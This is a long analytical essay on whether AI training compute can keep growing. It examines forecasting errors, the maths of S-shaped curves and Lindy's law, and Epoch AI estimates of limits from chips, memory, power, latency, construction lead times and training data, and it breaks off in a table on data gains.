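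AI compute grew 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which is 18 doublings. Moore's law would have produced two and a half. Someone who assumed that compute was following Moore's law would therefore have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of about seven. If growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law, progress from compute would be a seventh as fast.

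Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, people don't usually treat rising inputs as a sign of imminent breakthroughs, and he asked why AI should be different. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady.

*On AI and Compute* answers that the argument depends on how well people could judge AI's abilities at the time. If they had underestimated those abilities, the growth in compute could mean that AI was further along than it seemed. The post also argues that the absolute amount of compute might matter, since a system could become far more capable once it used as much as a human brain. Using a low estimate of 10^16 operations per second for the brain, it calculates that 18 years of human thought take about 10^25 FLOP.

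GPT-4 reached roughly that level in 2023 without matching an 18-year-old in everything, so reaching the threshold has not been decisive. The post included the caveat that better algorithms might still be missing. Garfinkel's record is also mixed. He was right that the growth of 2012 to 2017 could not last, and the scaling laws later confirmed that returns to compute diminish. But users found GPT-3 and GPT-4 far from disappointing. His argument is a reason to expect less from a given amount of compute, but it can't be used to predict how much more compute companies will buy or how much algorithms will improve.

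### Slowdowns that did not arrive

Forecasters have also erred by expecting trends to end too soon. Alexander's main example outside AI is solar power. By his account, the International Energy Agency forecast in successive editions of its annual *World Energy Outlook* that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. He also cites the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. His third example is the S-shaped curve fitted to METR's time horizons, which newer models quickly exceeded.

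Expecting solar power to keep growing at its old rate was also a serious mistake. Farmer and Lafond compared an optimistic scenario from the same agency, in which solar panels supply 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extension of the growth in solar capacity. The extension had solar power supplying 20 per cent of all energy by 2027, but in 2026 it is still far below that share. Farmer and Lafond offered the calculation only as perspective and gave no error estimate.

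In 2024, one forecaster estimated a 33 per cent chance that the number of chips per AI training run would grow much more slowly right after GPT-5. The forecaster assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts of electricity, more than any data centre then used. A further tenfold increase would take 2.5 gigawatts at a single site and years of construction. Critics replied that developers could spread a run over several data centres, as Google had already done with Gemini, and the forecaster accepted that the claim was probably wrong.

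This forecast is harder to judge than the ones for solar power. The argument about single sites failed, and GPT-5 was probably never the giant training run that the forecast assumed. But no run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known, so growth in the largest runs may have slowed for other reasons.

Alexander's list has its own bias, because he was collecting failed forecasts of slowdowns, so Carey's forecast would not have qualified. The list is good evidence that people often predict the end of a trend too early, but not that they do so more often than they predict it too late.

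### Why early data cannot settle the shape

Both kinds of error are easy to make because an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential for most of its rise. Let E be an exponential and M a ceiling. The logistic curve S that starts out like E and levels off at M is

S = E / (1 + E/M)

Dividing by E and rearranging gives

S/E = 1 − S/M

The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential thus equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10 per cent of its ceiling, the curve is only 10 per cent below the exponential, but it can grow by at most another factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings.

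| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

The growth rate is no better as a warning, because it falls by the same percentages. A curve that starts out growing at a logarithmic rate of 100 per cent a year is still growing at 90 per cent a year when it reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling.

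Measurements of AI are too imprecise to show such gaps. OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of two or three, but a logistic curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only when it reaches half its ceiling and has one doubling left. Many measurements together can reveal a smaller gap, but only if the earlier growth rate was steady, and for AI compute it was not.

The slowdown can also come quickly. A quantity that follows a logistic curve rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling in 6.3 times its initial doubling time. If it starts out doubling every 5.5 months, as training compute has, that rise takes just under three years.

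If the data are consistent with a trend being at either 1 or 10 per cent of its ceiling, the ceiling could be a hundred times the present level or only ten. A trend that still looks straight on a logarithmic chart is therefore not evidence against a nearby limit. Nor does the fact that every exponential trend must end give any reason to expect the end soon. Any estimate of the ceiling has to rest on other evidence, such as the supply of chips or the money available to buy them.

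### The "as long again" rule

Alexander agrees that the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't understand the drivers, he proposes Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the era of rapid scaling in AI from 2019, so in May 2026 the rule predicted about seven more years. He put the chance of it ending within two years at 22 per cent.

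That figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years so far and will last L years in total, the fraction t/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has at least s years left if L is at least t + s, which means that t/L is at most t/(t + s). Therefore

chance of at least s more years = t / (t + s)

chance of an end within s years = s / (t + s)

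With t = 7 and s = 2, the chance that the trend ends is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The result for random moments can be used as a forecast only if we also have no idea how long such trends usually last.

Setting s equal to t gives one half, so "as long again" is a median. The average under this formula is infinite, because very long trends remain too likely, although Alexander also calls "as long again" the average. A trend that has lasted seven years has a 10 per cent chance of ending within about nine months and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 63 years. The rule is therefore a reason not to be confident either that the trend will end early or that it will last another decade.

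It also depends on when the trend began, which is often a matter of choice.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median time left | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, fast growth in training compute | 16 years | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's "scaling era" | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

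The end of a trend is just as hard to define. In 2018, the trend in OpenAI's data was about six years old, so under the rule it would have lasted until about 2024. It stopped almost at once if defined as a doubling every 3.4 months, but was still going in 2025 if defined as exponential growth at whatever rate. OpenAI later added rougher data from before 2012, which show AI compute doubling about every two years from 1959. Under the rule, that trend would have lasted another 53 years from 2012, but it ended that year, when growth sped up.

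It is also doubtful that people consider a trend's future at a random moment in its life. They ask how long it will last when it has become striking, and an S-shaped curve makes its largest yearly gains at half its ceiling. If attention follows those gains, the question will tend to come up when only one doubling is left. But specialists may notice a trend very early, when most of its life is still ahead, which would bias the timing the other way. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of trends, including the many that ended before anyone charted them, and nobody has one.

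Known constraints matter more than either bias. A driver who has covered 300 kilometres on one tank of petrol should check the fuel gauge before expecting to cover another 300. Alexander accepts this, and offers the rule only to people who distrust the detailed models of AI progress. Some of the constraints on training compute can be measured. The largest training runs have been using a growing share of the world's chips, and if no run can use more than a tenth of them, the 2025 growth rate cannot last much beyond 2027. That makes the chance that compute growth will slow within two years much higher than 22 per cent, although better algorithms could still keep AI's abilities improving.

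## Limits from chips, memory, electricity and construction time

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, is the most detailed estimate of how large training runs can physically become. At the time, the largest runs had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and were growing fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's total. Epoch AI examined four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and latency (delays within a training run that adding chips cannot remove). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if a company was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

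### Four ceilings for 2030

For each constraint, Epoch AI estimated how much of the resource would exist in 2030, what share of it one company could use for a single training run, and how many FLOP that would allow. Most inputs were ranges, so the results are wide ranges.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
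| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, each of which needed about 1,700 watts counting cooling, networking and other equipment, or 27 megawatts (MW) in total. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per unit of energy, 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. This gives

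power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts (GW)

To find out whether one company could get 6 GW, Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow by 15 per cent a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Data centres for other purposes would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most capacity might control a third of this and use 80 per cent of its share for training, so it could put about 8 GW into one run.

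That is only slightly more than the run would need, and the 30 GW is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If total capacity grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 15, only about 12 GW would be left for AI, while growth of 20 per cent would leave about 60 GW. Epoch AI's range for a single run was therefore wide, from 2 to 45 GW.

Epoch AI expected individual sites to reach only 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so a training run of 8 GW would have to use several. Linked data centres must exchange their results after every update of the model. Even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of cable, the signals would take only 0.11 seconds per update, fast enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The volume of data is a tighter limit than the distance. A single fast network switch of 2024 would take about five seconds to pass on one update of a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit the run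 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches side by side, and Epoch AI thought this would be cheap and easy compared with finding the power.

It calculated that the run would need chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. It expected AI chip production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and new chips to get 44 per cent faster each year. In its median projection, one company could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

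Electricity therefore looked like the first limit and chips the second. But Epoch AI thought electricity supply would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power stations and very few can make advanced chips.

Some limits only delay growth, while others cap it because waiting does not remove them. A two-year wait for an electrical transformer, for example, delays a data centre but does not prevent it. Even so, if the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a one-year delay makes it a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been on any given date.

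### The shortest possible training run

Latency is a limit of this kind. Developers divide the training data into batches. The chips process all the tokens in a batch in parallel, and the model's parameters change before the next batch begins. Within each batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers one after another, first forwards and then backwards. Extra chips can share the work on a layer, but they cannot start on it before the previous layer is finished. The shortest possible training time is therefore

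minimum time = (D / B) × n × t

where D is the number of training tokens, B the number of tokens in a batch, n the number of layers and t the shortest time per layer. For eight chips in one server, Epoch AI estimated t at 110 microseconds (millionths of a second). Each layer requires eight large multiplications in a row, four forwards and four backwards. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the results between chips takes another 9.2.

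In one of Epoch AI's examples, the largest model anyone could train in nine months has roughly 700 trillion parameters and takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP to train. The model learns from 20 tokens per parameter, or 14 quadrillion in all. With batches of 60 million tokens, training takes 233 million steps, so a nine-month run allows a tenth of a second for each step. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough time for about 850 layers. In a very large cluster, the results also have to travel between servers, which raises the time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

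Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a critical size they hardly speed up learning. Epoch AI speculated that the critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, which would raise the ceiling about tenfold.

If the batch size stays fixed and the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, the minimum training time grows in proportion to training compute to the power of 2/3. A run with 1,000 times the compute then takes at least 100 times as long, even with unlimited chips. Better network layouts could raise the limit on the size of a run. Even without them, the low end of Epoch AI's range for that limit is 15 times the size of the run it expected for 2030.

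These figures are for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish an attempt at a problem before a computer can score it, and it writes the attempt one token at a time. At 35 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes, so a model could complete only about 8,000 in sequence in nine months. This isn't a firm limit on training, because developers can run many attempts in parallel and overlap them with the updates. But latency could become a problem sooner than the 2024 figures suggest.

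### Packaging, memory and wafers

AI chips have three scarce components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors on discs of silicon called logic wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks next to each processor and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, mostly using TSMC's CoWoS process.

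Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC has since expanded quickly. Its packaging capacity was on course for about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of over 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027. If these are year-end figures, both sets imply growth of 80 to 90 per cent a year from 2024 to 2027, near the top of the range that Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

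Packaging capacity is still tight. TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20 per cent, though it has not confirmed this. Suppliers now take up to eight months to deliver chipmaking tools, up from three to six. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could need up to seven times as much. TSMC can solve these problems by adding machines and factory space, so packaging delays growth but doesn't cap it.

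Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025. The four American chip designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of that year, partly because each chip now carries more. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. By Epoch AI's estimate, memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Allowing for error in the estimate of memory costs alone, the later share is between 60 and 67 per cent. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* cautions that the quarterly figures are less reliable than the yearly ones, which agree with several independent estimates.

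SK Hynix warned in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's 2027 and 2028 capacity. A memory maker benefits when buyers fear a long shortage, so the warning needs other evidence to support it. The company's accounts provide some, since its third-quarter operating profit was 80 per cent of revenue, a margin that would be very hard to earn if buyers had alternatives.

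Construction schedules also support the forecast that the memory shortage will last until 2030. In March, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that the supply of memory wafers was more than 20 per cent below demand and that new wafer capacity takes at least four to five years to secure. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* adds that new plants from Samsung and Micron are not due until 2028. But the shortage will last that long only if demand stays high. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since mid-year, largely because investors feared that spending on AI would slow.

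Until the new plants open, AI companies can get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Manufacturers have already moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, and the research firm Gartner forecast that PC shipments would fall by 10 per cent in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8 per cent. But AI companies can gain only a limited amount of memory this way, because HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory.

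AI chips are also displacing other products on TSMC's logic wafers. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that about 20 per cent of leading-edge wafers would go to AI chips, and it later estimated the actual share in 2024 and 2025 at only 11 per cent. The share is now rising fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60 per cent of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. AI's share of all leading-edge wafers is lower, because N3 is only one process and AI chips are moving to it from an older one. But the 20 per cent assumption now looks too low for the rest of the decade.

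As long as AI can take wafers from phones, the supply of AI chips can grow much faster than TSMC builds factories. When there are few wafers left to take, growth has to come from new factories and better chips. Epoch AI expected the output of leading-edge wafers to grow by 5 to 20 per cent a year. Combined with its 44 per cent improvement in each chip, the computing capacity produced each year would grow by a factor of only

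1.05 × 1.44 ≈ 1.5 to 1.20 × 1.44 ≈ 1.7

compared with about 2.5 today. Even this may be too high, because some of the improvement comes from putting more silicon into each chip. Blackwell, for example, combines two large processors.

A rough estimate puts this slowdown between 2029 and 2031. If chips improve by 44 per cent a year, AI's use of leading-edge wafers has to grow about 1.7-fold a year for capacity additions to grow 2.5-fold. AI used 11 per cent of these wafers in 2025, so at that rate it would be using all of them by then. Wafer supply is the closest to a cap of all the constraints on the supply of chips, although it limits the rate of growth and not the final amount.

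TSMC can raise that rate by investing more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that wafer output could grow by 27 per cent a year if TSMC's investment in factories grew by 50 per cent a year. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC's most advanced lines can meet only about a third of demand, and that it has turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips. Customers often order more than they need during a shortage, so the true gap may be smaller. TSMC has reason to be cautious about expanding, because a collapse in AI spending would leave it with idle factories.

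So far, supply is roughly in line with the 2024 study. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach almost 600 million by January 2030. A company would need about a sixth of that to have the 100 million in the study's median case.

### Capacity to serve users

The chips used to train models are also needed to run them for users. At a fixed model size, the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about 10-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

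To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A model first processes the whole input in parallel, at a speed limited by the chips' arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token at a time. This stage is limited by the speed of the memory, because the chips must fetch the model's parameters and its record of the earlier text for each token. Epoch AI calculated the time for both stages and adjusted its results to match 111 real tests.

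If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long programming session, they could produce only 500 million per second. Arithmetic capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and memory speed by a factor of 4.1, so in the long run arithmetic capacity limits output.

The estimate of demand is much weaker. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI every day. Epoch AI calculated that they would need 200 million output tokens per second if each used as many as an average Meta employee, or 4 billion if each used as many as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. The Apple figure is a spending limit, however, and engineers may stay well below it.

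The tenfold growth rate comes from the number of tokens that Google, and AI companies as a whole, processed over a year. These totals mix large models with small ones and input with output, and they count only tokens that companies served. If capacity grew 3.4-fold while the number of tokens grew tenfold, the average token must have used about a third as much capacity as before, unless companies had spare chips or moved some from training. Tenfold growth in tokens therefore doesn't mean tenfold growth in the need for chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller and more efficient models arguably made the growth possible.

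The shortage could be here already or years away, depending on which estimates are right. If the highest estimate of demand and the lowest estimate of supply are right, demand is already eight times supply. With the lowest estimate of demand and the highest estimate of supply, demand is a hundredth of supply. At the stated growth rates of 10x a year for demand and 3.4x for supply, it would then take ln 100 / ln(10/3.4), or 4.3 years, for demand to catch up. Capacity for long programming tasks is likely to run short first because they need the most capacity per answer.

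A shortage of computing power would raise the price of large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours by May 2026. A shortage would also make large training runs more expensive, since a company would give up more revenue for every chip it moved from serving customers to training.

### Power for the largest runs

The 2024 study assumed that training runs would become three times as long, but runs seem to have settled at about two months, close to the 72 days Meta took to train its Llama model. Without longer runs, 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require about 17 GW instead of 6 GW. The 8 GW that Epoch AI thought a single company could use would then allow only about 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, forecasts the same figure for the largest models of 2030.

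In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They divided the growth in training compute by the gains in energy efficiency and by the growth in the length of runs:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

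The forecasters expected training compute to keep growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and training runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent a year. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips had been improving by 40 per cent a year. They forecast that power demand would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. The lower figure matches the historical rate, while the higher one assumes that developers who cannot train for longer will use more chips instead. The forecasters acknowledge that developers might accept slower growth in compute. The forecast covers how much power developers would want, and it does not establish that power companies could supply 16 GW.

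The growth of individual data centres can be used to check the power forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Together these rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40 per cent a year, as the forecast assumed. In September 2026 the largest site Epoch AI listed was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 4 GW, the lower end of the forecast, in mid-2028 and 16 GW, the upper end, in early 2030. The lower end therefore looks readily achievable. The upper end would require sites far larger than the 5 GW that Epoch AI considered likely in 2024, or a training run spread over several sites.

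AI data centres could have over 100 GW of capacity worldwide by 2030, including over 50 GW in the United States, where the 2024 study forecast 30 GW. Fifty gigawatts would be almost 5 per cent of American generating capacity. Not all of the data centre capacity has to be near the largest training sites, because companies can run inference wherever power is available. In the power forecast, training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's electricity.

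A country can build that much, since the United States added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Power is also affordable relative to the chips. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that enough gas generating capacity to power one H100 would cost $1,500 to $4,000 to build and about $2,000 more to run, while the chip cost about $30,000. Electricity would add around 20 per cent to the cost of the hardware, rising to about 40 per cent by 2030 because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use.

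The problem is how long it takes to add electricity supply. Gas and solar plants can be ready in under two years, but in 2024 new American power stations waited an average of five years for a connection to the grid. Transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two years. Gas plants may also need new pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, considered a serious obstacle.

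Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site or building next to an existing power station. Amazon, for example, signed a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs, and they wanted to limit the arrangement to 300 MW. Only 27 American power stations had more than 2.5 GW of capacity in 2024, and other customers had already contracted for much of their output. New on-site plants can avoid the queue for a grid connection, but they still need turbines or solar panels, fuel and permits. Electricity is therefore mainly a source of delay this decade. Epoch AI thought that suppliers could add about 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead, but that going far beyond that would take an unprecedented effort.

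### Lead times and the trillion-dollar cluster

In its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI argues that the time from planning a project to having the finished model in use will get longer as AI companies grow. Larger investments require new kinds of construction, which take longer.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
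| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years as the investment grows from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly a year for each of the four tenfold increases.

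Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because nobody knows how much revenue the resulting models would generate. Epoch AI expects them to fund an increase of about tenfold, then look at the revenue from the new models before deciding whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last, so growth slows. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

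The rule of one extra year per tenfold increase explains only part of that delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the rule adds a little under two years and gives a date of about 2032. At the current growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding a year to that would lower growth to 1.8-fold a year. For the date to slip to 2035, growth would have to fall to about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate, but doesn't show how they add up to five years. It also says each tenfold increase might add only four months, which would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about seven months.

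Long lead times slow growth only if companies wait for results before they order more. A company that starts on its next data centre while the last one is still being built can keep growing at the old rate. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that companies are doing this. Memory buyers have committed to purchases up to two years ahead, and builders have taken the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, a little faster than Epoch AI assumed. In its newsletter, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, its database listed a projection of 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion by January 2028.

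Even so, that projection implies slower growth than before. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If Hyperion sets the next record for a single site 18 months later with 3.7 million, the record will have doubled in about ten months, compared with every seven months until then. A larger site would have to be under construction already to open by January 2028. Such a site may exist but be missing from Epoch AI's database, which covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

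## Whether training data will run out

Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, but they cannot quickly increase the amount of text people have written. Data was the most uncertain of the four limits that Epoch AI examined in 2024. The low end of Epoch AI's estimated range for data is too small for the largest training runs it now forecasts for 2030.

### The stock of human text

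Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text exists, and revised their figures in 2024. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raises the median to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) judged from filtering experiments that only 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to use. They then multiplied the usable part by between two and five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. A fifth of 510 trillion, counted three times, is about 300 trillion tokens, which is the effective stock they report. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

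Web text grows by only about 3 per cent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Training datasets grow much faster, with estimates of 2.4 times a year (Villalobos and colleagues), 2.7 times (Epoch AI's 2025 report) and 3.7 times (an Epoch AI page on dataset trends). Starting from the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, a dataset would reach 300 trillion after 3.4 years at the slowest rate and 2.3 years at the fastest. Villalobos and colleagues, who also allowed for limits on compute, give 2028 as their median date for using the whole stock, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

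Their original paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, because it put the stock at only 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can usefully train on the same data more than once. The estimate of the stock rose thirtyfold, but if data use grows 2.4 times a year, that delays the run-out date by just under four years. The date is therefore much less uncertain than the size of the stock.

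It is hard to tell how close the largest training runs have come to using up the available data, because their developers mostly keep dataset sizes secret. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report, describes a smaller developer's model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of them from a public Nvidia collection.

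### Data and the square root of compute

Balanced training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A training run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters. If tokens and parameters grow in equal proportion, a run with 100 times the compute would need ten times as many of each, or 410 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters. That token count is roughly the effective stock of training data that Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028.

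If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest training runs will run short of text in mid-2028. If the supply of chips slows growth to 2.5-fold a year, the shortage will come two years later, in mid-2030.

Training a smaller model on more tokens, which makes it cheaper to run, brings the limit forward. With r tokens per parameter, a dataset of D tokens supports a run of

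C = 6 × D² / r

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that five times the usual ratio would exhaust the stock about a year earlier.

Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may also need more text. Measurements from January 2025 suggest that a model using one in eight of its parameters at a time learns best from about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a model using all of them, and a model using one in 32 from about six times as many. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 put the best ratio for an ordinary model at 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio 410 trillion tokens would support only about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest runs would reach that level around the end of 2026.

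Models can still improve without the best ratio of data to model size, but less efficiently. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers with a fixed dataset could keep gaining by enlarging their models, until progress levels off. The total gain could equal that from up to 100 times more compute when data and model size grow together.

### How often a model can reread the same text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this benefit and described it with

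effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 14, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 15 times as much.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, object that under this formula repeating data never makes a model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Their simplest correction adds to the loss a penalty proportional to R × N/U, which grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to its data.

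They tested a fuller version on a budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The older formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, and the larger one had the lower loss.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes. Five passes over a text are then worth about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text, which matches the tripling in the estimate of the stock. For models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten passes.

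When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. This suggests that the largest developers will be able to reuse their text fewer times as their models grow, because those models are growing much faster than the web. But the 2-billion-parameter model is a thousandth of the size of the one in the Grok 4 example, so the exact limit at the frontier is unknown.

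Better training methods can get more out of each token. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent with strong weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. Kim and colleagues combined weight decay with averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.17 times less data to match the best result of standard methods. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, but their fitted trends suggest that the gain persists with more data.

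### Images, private text and paid experts

Other kinds of data could extend the stock. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the text let them scale about twice as far. Images and video are more plentiful, but nobody knows how much text they can replace. Counting each image and each second of video as 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. They concluded that this would not prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI later thought that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, if it improved useful abilities as much as text does.

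The data needed for balanced training grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the data supports four times the compute. The table shows how long each gain would delay a data shortage if frontier models could make full use of it.

| Gain in data | Compute supported | Extra years at 4.5-fold growth | Extra years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (code) | 4 times | 0.9 | 1.5 |
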